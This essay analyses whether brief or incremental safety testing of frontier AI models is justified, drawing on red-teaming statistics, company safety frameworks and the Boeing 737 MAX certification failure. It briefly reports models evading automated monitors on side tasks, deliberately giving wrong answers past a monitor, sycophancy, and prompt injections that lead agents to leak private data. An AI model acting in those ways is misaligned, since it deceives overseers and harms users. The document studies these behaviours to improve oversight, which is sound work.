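Better statistics can get more information from a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each prompt would cause a failure, not just whether it did. A prompt that a model nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries.

The riskiest prompt in a large set is usually riskier than the riskiest in a small one. Jones and colleagues found that if *p* is the failure probability of the riskiest prompt among *n*, then −log(−log *p*) rises roughly linearly with log *n*. They fit this line to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test and extended it to estimate the highest failure probability in a larger set.

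Researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 90,000 prompts, mostly for requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. For 86% of these misuse forecasts, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is rough, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%, but the test used only a hundredth as many prompts. Across a wider range of settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

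Even a very small chance of a harmful answer matters when a model has many users. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%. An ordinary test of 1,000 of those prompts would have a 99% chance of finding none.

This work is good evidence that a better method can replace a much longer test, but the forecasts assume that future prompts will resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers or customers who find new uses for it. Their largest forecasts covered hundreds of thousands of prompts, while companies' models can receive billions.

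### Rare problems can be the worst ones

When testers are finding fewer new problems, the remaining ones may still be serious. How soon testers find a problem depends on how often their probes trigger it, not on how much harm it causes when triggered. Böhme and Falk's fuzzer found one real security vulnerability in seconds but never found two others.

Suppose testers find 40 ways to make a model swear in the first week and one new problem in the eighth, a way to get detailed help with a biological weapon. The weekly number of new problems has fallen by 97.5%, but the eighth week of testing was much more valuable. The GPT-4 tester who said some dangerous capabilities took two months to find may have seen something similar.

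Companies may also make this pattern more likely by fixing common problems first. The remaining problems take more skill to find, and skilled attackers may be the most dangerous. But hard-to-find problems are not always severe. About 100,000 attempts in Anthropic's public bounty produced two jailbreaks, and both worked on simpler tasks that also had legitimate uses. Shirai and colleagues counted all bugs equally, so their results don't show whether the bugs found later were milder.

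### What makes discoveries pick up again

Testers can find fewer new problems over time because they have run out of ideas. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the rate at which testers find vulnerabilities as a power law, C/t^α, where t is time. A small α describes a creative tester who keeps finding new kinds of flaw after the easy ones are gone. The rate on day 100 is 1% of the rate on day 1 if α = 1, and 10% if α = 0.5. In this model, more creative testers can find more vulnerabilities even if they work more slowly.

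*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several testing methods on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. With the same number of queries, experts working by hand found 12 vulnerabilities, an existing automated method found 23, and the paper's new automated search found 47. The new search kept finding problems after the others had levelled off.

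That is only one experiment on one model, but it shows how testers can misread a plateau. Those who had used only the older methods could have concluded that few problems were left. The new class of attack that both GPT-Red and human contestants used against GPT-5.1 would also have made any curve that had already flattened rise again.

Discoveries can even speed up when the method stays the same. Böhme and Falk noticed an unexpected jump in how much of one program's code their fuzzer had reached. When they ran it for three months, they saw two separate phases of steady progress. A team that stopped during the first phase would have had no sign of the second.

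If a company gives a model a new feature, such as a browser or memory, the fact that earlier testing had stopped finding new problems is no evidence about what can go wrong with that feature. The company needs to start counting new problems again for the parts of the model's behaviour that could have changed.

### What a company would have to publish

A company that stops testing after a week may be right to do so. To show this, it would have to publish much more than the number of days:

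- How many different problems testers had found at several points during testing, with the number of probes or expert hours at each point. The company should separate these by severity and by testing method.
- How many problems testers had seen exactly once, and how they decided whether two problems were different.
- The number of trials in any test that found no failures, and the highest failure rate that this leaves possible.
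- How often attacks succeeded at several numbers of attempts, and whether attackers could automate their work or rewind conversations.
- When testers last tried a new technique, and what they found with it.
- How much remaining risk the company had decided to accept before testing began. Without this, it could simply stop on the launch date and call the result acceptable.

Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 bounty includes several of these things, so outsiders can see the weaknesses in the 1,000-hour figure. A company could publish most of the rest without describing any attack in detail.

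Outsiders could then check the company's estimate against what people find after launch. Suppose the company estimated that one probe in 1,000 would reveal a new problem, but an outside team finds ten in its first 1,000 probes. The company's testers may have missed a technique the outsiders knew, or they may have underestimated how many problems remained. Either would be a good reason to test the next model differently.

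## Whether a small step from the last model justifies a lighter test

If testers found model A acceptable and model B differs little from it, a company can argue that only the differences need testing. Aviation regulators approve changed aircraft in much the same way, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The argument works if the approval of A was right and still holds, if B is close to A in the ways that matter, and if a small change in a model can't cause a large change in risk.

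If testers judge B by its small lead over A, any mistake they made with A carries over to B. Suppose a company treats a score of 50 on some test as dangerous, and A scored 40 when the company approved it. A year later, B scores 58 with a better scaffold, and A scores 55 when testers rerun it with the same scaffold. B's three-point lead doesn't show that B is safe, because both models are above the danger threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats the result of any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving.

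Model A may also have been approved only narrowly. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it wrote that confidently ruling out its capability thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult", and it repeated the warning for Opus 4.6. The approval of a model like that provides little assurance about its successor.

### When the rules call for a full assessment

Anthropic used to decide partly by numbers whether a new model needed a comprehensive assessment. Its 2024 policy called for one when a model had at least four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for more efficient training methods) of the last model to go through one, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had built up. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could keep its existing safeguards only if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from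 the thresholds.

Google DeepMind's original Frontier Safety Framework, also from 2024, had similar triggers. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It also planned to set its warning levels low enough to flag a model that might reach a dangerous ability before the next round of tests.

Training compute has since become a less reliable guide. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without major new training runs. A rule that requires new tests after a set period can catch improvements that a rule based on training compute misses.

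Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, relies more on the company's judgement of which improvements are significant. Anthropic must publish a new risk analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Otherwise, it covers its public models together in a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date could wait about seven months for the next report. These rules govern publication, and Anthropic may well test smaller updates anyway.

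OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, but it covers incremental updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". OpenAI has to do at least some testing to find out whether an update qualifies.

Every model the framework covers goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests with warning levels that OpenAI sets in advance. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by experts, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. If the scores stay below the warning levels, the group can skip the deep dive.

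Using automated tests to decide when experts do a deep dive is a sensible way to save their time if the tests tend to raise false alarms rather than miss real dangers. But a poor scaffold can produce a misleadingly low score, and then nobody does the deep dive that would have exposed the mistake. OpenAI also planned periodic deep dives to check the automated tests, which would help if done often enough. The company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

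The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) makes a full assessment the default. Companies that sign it agree to do one before releasing any model it covers, although they can reuse earlier work that still applies. They must reassess a model if its abilities change materially, for example through further training or access to more tools. If they made the change deliberately, they must finish reassessing the model before releasing the changed version.

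The code allows a lighter process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company has to show this separately for each type of risk, and the model must meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the model to cause that kind of harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark. The company can disregard a minor increase in ability that doesn't materially raise the risk.
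- The company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

A model that qualifies doesn't need an independent outside evaluation for that risk. This exemption mostly helps with smaller versions of a model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models. If the company shows that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little more to do for them. A successor that is clearly stronger than the reference model would usually fail the second condition.

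### How large a step is

The change from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 looks tiny or huge depending on the test. On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, the score went from 80.9% to 80.8%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the model has to infer a rule from a few examples, the score rose from 37.6% to 68.8%, so the share of puzzles the model got wrong fell by half.

Neither test measures danger directly, but the results of Anthropic's safety tests were also uneven. The company found that Opus 4.6 had about the same overall rate of misaligned behaviour as Opus 4.5, but was better at completing suspicious side tasks without being noticed by automated monitors. Anyone who compared only the overall rates would have missed this change, though Anthropic didn't think it was serious enough to affect the release.

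Even on a single measure, a small gain can have a large effect. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps, and a model has to get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 98% of the time, its chance of completing the attack is

0.98^50 ≈ 36%.

If the success rate per step rises to 99%, the chance of completing the attack is

0.99^50 ≈ 61%.

A test of single steps of an attack would show a gain of one percentage point, while a test of whole attacks would show a gain of about 24. Real models can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so their numbers would differ. But a company that wants to call a new model a small step from the last one should test it on complete tasks as well as short questions.

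An average across many tests can hide an important change in one of them. The EU code avoids this by requiring a model to score no higher than the reference model on every relevant benchmark. This works if the benchmarks cover whatever changed, including any new tools or greater autonomy.

### When one release crosses a threshold

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July 2026, rated the GPT-5.6 models, including Sol, as "High" for cybersecurity. Eight weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level.

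Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model can reach the Critical level by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and developing working attacks on them without human help. The 2025 framework called for halting further development at that level until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards. A judgement that Sol was safe enough to release therefore couldn't cover Astra, however recent that judgement was.

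OpenAI described Astra as a significant step up in cybersecurity, not a minor update, but the case still shows how quickly an approval can go out of date. It also shows that a few days of testing can raise a concern that takes weeks to settle. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a few days of internal evaluations, along with expert assessments, were enough for the company to conclude on 6 August that it could no longer rule out the Critical level. OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold more than three weeks later, on 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running further evaluations.

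OpenAI added protections before it had a final answer. It required its strictest security for work involving Astra and monitored all use of the model with tools. It estimated that monitoring generally added about 20% to the computing power the monitored work needed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a similar approach, in which the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. This approach makes a short test much easier to defend, because an unclear result leads to stronger safeguards instead of an approval.

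A small improvement can take a model across a threshold if its predecessor was already close. Suppose the threshold is a score of 100. A 5% improvement takes one model from 96 to 100.8, but takes another only from 50 to 52.5. Only the second model's developer has a reasonable case for a lighter test. A company that wants to justify lighter testing by how little its model has improved therefore has to publish how far the last model was from the threshold and how uncertain that estimate was.

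### Many small steps

Suppose a company releases ten models in a row, each 8% stronger than the one before. By the tenth release, the models are

1.08^10 ≈ 2.16

times as strong as the original. If the company does a full assessment only when a model is at least 50% stronger than its immediate predecessor, it will never do one.

The remedy is to compare each new model with the last one that was fully assessed. The fifth release is then about 47% stronger than that model and the sixth is about 59% stronger, so the sixth needs a full assessment, after which it becomes the new point of comparison.

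Imprecise tests make the problem worse. On a test with 400 independent questions, two models that score around 50% have to differ by about seven percentage points before testers can be reasonably confident that the gap isn't due to chance. If each release scores two points higher than the last, testers could truthfully report "no significant difference" ten times while the score rises by 20 points.

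Under its older policy, Anthropic compared each model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment, and a six-month trigger limited how long small changes could build up. Under the 2026 policy, it compares a new model with every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly, including in a system card. If Anthropic publishes such an analysis for each small update, the point of comparison rises with every release, and no single model may ever seem significantly more capable. The regular Risk Reports are the main protection against this, as long as they cover the total change and not just what is new since the last report.

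OpenAI's framework covers any release with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that its existing safeguards don't address. Because the threshold is fixed, a series of small steps should eventually produce a model that the framework covers. The rule for incremental updates is weaker because it depends on gains being unexpected, and repeated gains of 8% would soon be expected.

The EU code has the firmest protection because it normally requires a reference model to have completed the full assessment. A model that skipped parts of it presumably can't become the reference for the next one. The code makes an exception for models that were on the market before its publication in July 2025. The exception shouldn't matter much for the strongest models now, because they score far higher than anything available then.

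Companies also need to keep the reference model available. When a test becomes too easy, testers can run its replacement on both the reference model and the new one. They can also give both models the latest scaffold, which would catch mistakes like the one with A and B. Without the old model, the company has only its old scores and can't tell how much of the change in scores comes from the model and how much from better testing.

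### Testing one version and releasing another

A company that tests a checkpoint and releases a later version also relies on the argument that a small change justifies less testing, though the change is smaller than the one between successive models. According to The Decoder, a former OpenAI technical employee called this bad practice, but OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

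That may be true, and testing checkpoints has advantages. It gives staff more time to fix problems, and slow work such as trials with human participants can start before training ends. OpenAI's framework also provides for testing a suitable checkpoint when a model might pose a severe risk during development. But "nearly identical" could mean that OpenAI changed only a few settings, or it could mean that OpenAI trained the model further and saw similar average scores, which would be much weaker evidence.

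The checkpoints of Opus 4.6 had different strengths, which is a reason for caution. Anthropic responded by counting every checkpoint's scores, a cautious way to estimate what a model can do. This works less well for safeguards, because an early checkpoint's refusals are no evidence that the released version will still refuse.

Late changes can affect behaviour even when a model keeps its name, as the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic did. OpenAI could support its claim by describing what it changed after the checkpoint and rerunning its automated tests on the final version. It should compare individual answers as well as total scores, because two versions that each get 400 of 500 questions right could miss entirely different questions, in which case their results would differ on 200. A model can also give different answers to the same question, so OpenAI would need to check whether the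 two versions' answers differ more than one version's answers do across repeated runs.

Most of this comparison would take hours of computer time rather than weeks of expert work. If the two versions match closely, the company can reasonably rely on the human tests it did on the checkpoint. If they don't, it should repeat those tests in the areas that changed. Skipping the comparison would be hard to justify as a better method, since automated tests make it so quick.

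## The Boeing 737 MAX and approval by comparison with an earlier design

Aviation regulators have used derivative certification for decades, approving a changed aircraft mainly by examining how it differs from one they have already approved. The best-known failure of this method is the Boeing 737 MAX, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved in March 2017 as a new version of an airliner from 1967. Two MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

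The approval took about five years, so a lack of time does not explain what went wrong. Boeing and the FAA assessed the changes piece by piece, and the FAA did not get the information it needed about the most dangerous one. An AI company could make both mistakes however long it spends on testing.

### How derivative certification works

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft's design. A manufacturer that changes an approved design can apply for an amended certificate, unless the change is substantial enough to require a new one. The MAX was the 12th derivative of the original 737.

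The Changed Product Rule, section 21.101 of the US aviation regulations, determines which safety standards a derivative has to meet. By default, everything the manufacturer changes, and everything the change affects, must meet the standards in force on the date of the application. The exceptions appear in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the work of a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. A manufacturer can use an older standard that is still adequate if one of these conditions applies:

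- The change is not significant.
- The change does not affect the part in question.
- Meeting the latest standard would add little to safety or would be impractical.

A derivative can therefore combine standards from several decades. Some of the MAX's standards dated from 1967, and Boeing chose to meet others that came into force after it applied for certification.

In July 2012 the FAA classed the MAX as a significant change, so the latest standards applied unless Boeing could justify an exception. One standard would have required a modern crew-alerting system, which shows pilots what has failed and helps them decide what to deal with first. Such systems have been common on new designs since 1982. Boeing argued that fitting one would be impractical and too expensive for the safety it added, and the FAA agreed. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report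 by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, quotes an internal presentation in which Boeing employees planned to ask finance staff how to structure "our cost story".

Regulators have good reasons to approve aircraft this way. When a part has flown for decades, engineers have had time to find its faults, and replacing it could introduce new ones. Pilots also have less to learn if the cockpit stays familiar. Over five years, airlines worldwide averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. That figure covers both new designs and derivatives, so it can't show that derivatives are as safe as new designs. But derivatives make up much of the world's fleet, and crashes could hardly have been so rare if this kind of approval often failed.

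The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the rule worked well for separate changes but was inadequate for judging their combined effect, their interaction with the rest of the aircraft, and the resulting demands on the crew.

### From larger engines to two crashes

In December 2010 Boeing's main competitor, Airbus, launched the A320neo, which Airbus promised would use up to 15% less fuel. Boeing had been planning an entirely new aircraft. In 2011, after American Airlines warned that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus, Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new design.

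The new engines were larger, and the 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. If the nose rises too high, the aircraft can stall, which means its wings stop producing enough lift.

Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). To achieve this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail.

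Boeing originally designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. One of them, the chief project engineer, later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he had not known at the time that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

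Boeing did not update its safety analysis after the redesign. It had analysed Revision C of the software requirements, which contained only high-speed settings. It added the low-speed settings in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the low-speed settings did not require a new analysis.

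The sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The MAX had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS acted on only one sensor's reading. In 2015 a Boeing employee who reviewed designs on the FAA's behalf asked whether the failure of one sensor could cause trouble. Boeing had already studied a worse case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. It had rated that case as catastrophic, so it did not update the study when it added MCAS. The study therefore never covered what could happen if MCAS acted on a single false reading.

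Boeing relied on pilots to deal with any malfunction. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, and Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds. The stabiliser would then have moved

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees,

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. But in a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond, long enough for the stabiliser to move more than twice as far. The pilot described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that it told the FAA, and the rules did not require it to.

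Boeing's failure calculations also relied on a generous assumption. The probability of a hazardous MCAS failure had to be no more than one in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by one in 1,000, to allow for how rarely the aircraft would be flying in certain conditions. A system with a one in 10,000 chance of failing would therefore have met the target:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000.

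The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this was not standard industry practice. In its view, the one in 1,000 figure was for choosing which handling tests to fly.

The first serious malfunction did not cause a crash. In October 2018 a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew how to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. Afterwards the captain reported several warnings, but not the stabiliser's movements or how the crew had stopped them.

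The next day, 29 October, the same aircraft took off with a different crew, as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots on how to respond when the stabiliser moved on its own, but it let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff with 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

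### Why five years of review missed the danger

The sensor that fed MCAS was the same as on the previous generation of 737s. Under the Changed Product Rule, reviewers look at each change and the areas it affects. Adding MCAS did not affect the sensor, so the sensor fell outside the review. But a false reading could now cause MCAS to move the tail, which made a familiar fault much more dangerous. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that reviewers also examine "areas affecting a change".

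Boeing's application listed 201 significant changes: 56 to the airframe, 94 to aircraft systems, 36 to propulsion and 15 to the payload. The company presented its evidence one change at a time, although the rule's designers had intended reviewers to treat the whole aircraft as affected until someone showed otherwise. The number of possible pairs among 201 changes is

201 × 200 / 2 = 20,100.

In most of those pairs, the two changes are unrelated, but someone has to work out which pairs are exceptions. Checking all 20,100 would still have missed the combination that caused the crashes, because the sensor was not on the list of changes.

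Boeing's engineers also underestimated how new MCAS was, partly because a version already flew on a military tanker based on the Boeing 767. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the two versions differed enough that Boeing should have clearly pointed MCAS out to the FAA. Because nobody marked MCAS for closer study, Boeing designed no tests of how well crews could cope with it.

The FAA had also handed much of the review to Boeing's own staff. Most aviation regulators delegate some of this work because manufacturers have expertise that regulators lack. For the MAX, the FAA initially let Boeing's staff approve about 40% of the certification plans. It delegated more as the project went on, including the MCAS safety documents, which it had first kept for its own review. Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers.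 Among the Boeing staff whose job was to represent the FAA, 39% of those who responded to a 2016 survey said they perceived "undue pressure".

The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not consider heavy delegation unsafe if the regulator stays closely involved, but the FAA did not stay closely involved with MCAS. Boeing had scattered the description of the system across several documents, many of them revisions of paperwork for the previous 737. The panel, whose members had read the certification documents, believed that FAA specialists would probably have demanded a separate analysis of MCAS if they had fully understood it. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise the nose.

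Some of the confusion was deliberate. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, emphasising that it was a new function could lead to "a greater certification and training impact".

Boeing had a financial reason to avoid a simulator training requirement. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Within hours of the MCAS redesign in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to remove references to MCAS from the manual for flight crews. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could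 not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that Boeing and the FAA had nevertheless followed the established process. The audit blamed FAA guidance that did not properly cover adding new technology to existing models. It also found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Following the established process is therefore weak evidence of safety if the process does not cover the change that matters.

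Boeing also cut corners within the five years. In 2012 it saved money by removing 2,000 hours from its regression testing of the aircraft's electronics, which checks that things that worked before still work. The House report doesn't show that those hours would have exposed the problem with MCAS. The failure to repeat the safety analysis in 2016 is a much clearer case of corner-cutting. Boeing still had about a year before the FAA's approval, and a new analysis could have shown what one bad sensor would do at low speed.

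### Whether a new certificate would have helped

After the crashes, a committee set up by the US transportation secretary asked a range of experts whether requiring a new type certificate, with a full review under current standards, would have led to closer scrutiny of the MAX or a safer aircraft. All of them said it would not. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this conclusion "utterly incorrect" in a letter to the Senate, because the amended certificate had let Boeing avoid modern requirements such as those for crew alerting.

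The engineer has a point about the alerts, since both crews faced several warnings at once and some experts think a modern alerting system might have reduced the confusion. But a full review would probably have kept the most damaging assumption, that pilots respond within about four seconds. That figure came from the FAA's own guidance for test flights, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support it. In a NASA study, qualified airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected something to go wrong.

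A full review can miss the same danger as a lighter one if both rely on the same mistaken assumption. The Boeing 787 was a new design and went through a full review, but regulators grounded it worldwide in January 2013 after two battery fires. US accident investigators found that Boeing had relied on flawed safety assumptions and that the FAA's oversight had been inadequate.

The transportation secretary's committee did accept that reviewers should look harder at how a changed part interacts with the rest of the aircraft and at how changes build up over time. It largely agreed with the international panel on this.

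### Repairs and unfinished reforms

When the FAA (2021) summarised its review of the repaired MAX, the first two safety issues it listed were MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands. Boeing's redesign used both sensors and stopped MCAS from activating repeatedly. In January 2020 the company also recommended simulator training, which it had spent years trying to avoid.

The FAA appointed a board of independent experts to evaluate the redesign, but not all of the new testing was independent. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The tests were meant to check the assumption about pilot reaction times that had contributed to the crashes.

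After the House inquiry, Congress passed a certification reform law in 2020 with support from both parties (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report*, 2021).

Changing the rule for derivatives has taken longer. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations in the 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, but the office still lists two as open. One is to update the Changed Product Rule so that it deals properly with new technology and exceptions.

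### How far the comparison with AI goes

In several ways, the argument for testing only what has changed is weaker for AI models than for aircraft.

Boeing based the MAX on an aircraft family that had been in service for about 50 years, long enough for airlines to discover most of its faults. AI models have much shorter histories. Only eight weeks separated the GPT-5.6 system card from Astra's release, so rare or slowly developing problems in GPT-5.6 had little time to appear.

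Engineers can also calculate how far a stabiliser will move in four seconds and trace which systems receive a sensor's readings. AI developers have no comparable way to predict everything that a round of training will change. For example, the GPT-4o update made the model flatter its users, a behaviour that OpenAI's launch tests did not measure. An exception for parts that a change does not affect therefore makes little sense within a model, because nobody can reliably say which behaviours a change will leave alone.

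Physics was not much help in predicting how the MAX's pilots would respond either, and that was mainly where Boeing went wrong. The Joint Authorities Technical Review distinguished an aircraft, in which effects are roughly proportional to their causes, from an aircraft together with its crew, in which a small cause can have a very large effect. An AI model in use is more like the aircraft with its crew, because what happens depends on how the model, its tools and its users respond to one another.

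The software around a model does have separate parts, so the lesson of the unchanged sensor applies directly to it. The monitor that reliably caught Sol's deliberate wrong answers missed most of Astra's. A company that reviewed only what was new in Astra could have assumed that the monitor would still work. The company needs to list every safeguard that the new model relies on and test each one again with that model.

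The gap between Revision C and Revision E also resembles the gap between a checkpoint and the model a company releases. However, an AI company can check much more easily whether its later changes mattered.

Boeing also needed the FAA's approval before any airline could fly passengers on the MAX. The US requires no such approval for AI models, so companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves whether their tests justify a release. The MAX shows that requiring approval is not enough to ensure safety if the regulator is short of staff and information. But the FAA could still ground the aircraft and require changes before it flew again.

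AI companies' biggest advantage over Boeing in this comparison is the cost of testing. An AI company can put a model through thousands of simulated tasks at no risk to anyone, whereas Boeing could not build thousands of copies of the MAX and fly each into a different emergency. This largely removes the argument that a full retest is impractical, at least for automated tests. Tests that need biologists or skilled attackers remain expensive.

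Being able to retest easily also helps only if the version tested is the one that will be used. Boeing could have repeated its analysis of Revision C any number of times without learning what MCAS would do at low speed, because Revision C did not include the low-speed settings.

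## New features and behaviours that existing tests miss

A company can rerun all its old tests on the version it plans to release and still miss a serious failure, because that version may do things no old test covers. Many early tests were designed for systems that read and wrote text, so they check whether the words of an answer are acceptable. Newer products can also speak, interpret images, use software tools, remember past conversations, work for many hours and interact with other AI agents.

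New features can cause harm even when the model's text looks harmless. Speech can be harmful because of whose voice it resembles. An image can carry a forbidden request that the text beside it doesn't contain. An agent with tools can make an unwanted payment and then report it in polite, ordinary language. Memory gives attackers private information to steal. On a long task, a model has time to run into obstacles and try riskier ways around them. Other agents can give it goals that no user asked for.

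In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the attacks that GPT-Red made directly through chat, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). When the attacks were hidden in material that agents read, such as emails and web pages, 3.77% succeeded. The two tests used different kinds of attack, so the 75-fold gap is only a rough comparison, but testing the chat window alone would have made Sol look much safer than it was.

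### New abilities and new routes to harm

A new feature can give the model a new ability, such as imitating a voice, or create a new way to cause harm by letting the model affect something it couldn't reach before. For example, a model that writes convincing emails becomes riskier once a user connects it to their email account, even if the model hasn't changed.

Testers can measure an ability on the model alone, but they need the whole product, with its accounts, permissions and filters, to check the routes by which that ability could cause harm. So if a company justifies lighter testing by showing that its new model scores about the same as the last one, it has shown nothing about new routes.

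### GPT-4o's voice

GPT-4o's speech mode brought both kinds of change. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI reused its text tests by converting the questions into synthetic speech. It scored only the words of the model's spoken answers, except where it had to judge the sound itself, as in tests of voice imitation. The model avoided unsafe answers 93% of the time in speech and 95% in text, which is good evidence that its refusals carried over to speech.

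Scores based on transcripts couldn't measure how the answers sounded. OpenAI acknowledged that a transcript leaves out sound effects and changes of voice, and that synthetic questions may lack the background noise and varied intonation of real conversations.

A transcript would not have shown the model's rare, unintended imitations of users' voices, which human testers found. More than 100 outside red-teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, tested versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. Ten started on early checkpoints, and 65 took part in the last phase, when they talked to the model in real time through the phone app.

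OpenAI responded by training the model to use only preset voices and adding software that checks the voice during each answer and stops the answer if the voice is wrong. In OpenAI's own tests, the software caught every meaningful deviation. About 4% of its alarms were false in English, and about 5% in other languages.

OpenAI dealt with the problem by making these changes during a limited trial of the speech mode, before most customers could use it. It tested speech less thoroughly for severe risks. Most of its Preparedness Framework tests, and the outside assessments of dangerous abilities, covered text and images but not speech.

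### ChatGPT Agent

Most of the new risk from ChatGPT Agent came from what it could access. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) describes a system that could browse the web, run code and read accounts that users connected, such as Google Drive. The underlying model was about as resistant to known jailbreaks as o3, and about as skilled at hacking and AI research.

On OpenAI's older test of forbidden requests, the agent avoided unsafe answers at least 98.8% of the time in every category. But it resisted only 67% of attacks that used web pages to try to make it fetch private data and send it to an attacker, compared with 75% for an earlier browsing agent based on o3. These attack figures are for the model without the product's other protections. The agent also correctly refused 89% of risky financial tasks, such as transferring money between accounts, compared with 98% for the earlier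 agent. The older text test did not reveal either weakness.

OpenAI limited what the agent could do at launch:

- It turned off memory, so that attackers could not trick the agent into revealing what it remembered.
- It restricted internet access from the part of the product that runs code.
- It trained the agent to ask before taking important actions. In tests, the agent asked before every financial transaction.
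- It added a "Watch Mode" that pauses the agent on sensitive sites, such as email and banking, when the user stops supervising it.

Some of the supporting evidence was thin. Testers tried eight tasks in which the agent might share sensitive data by mistake, and it passed all eight. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as

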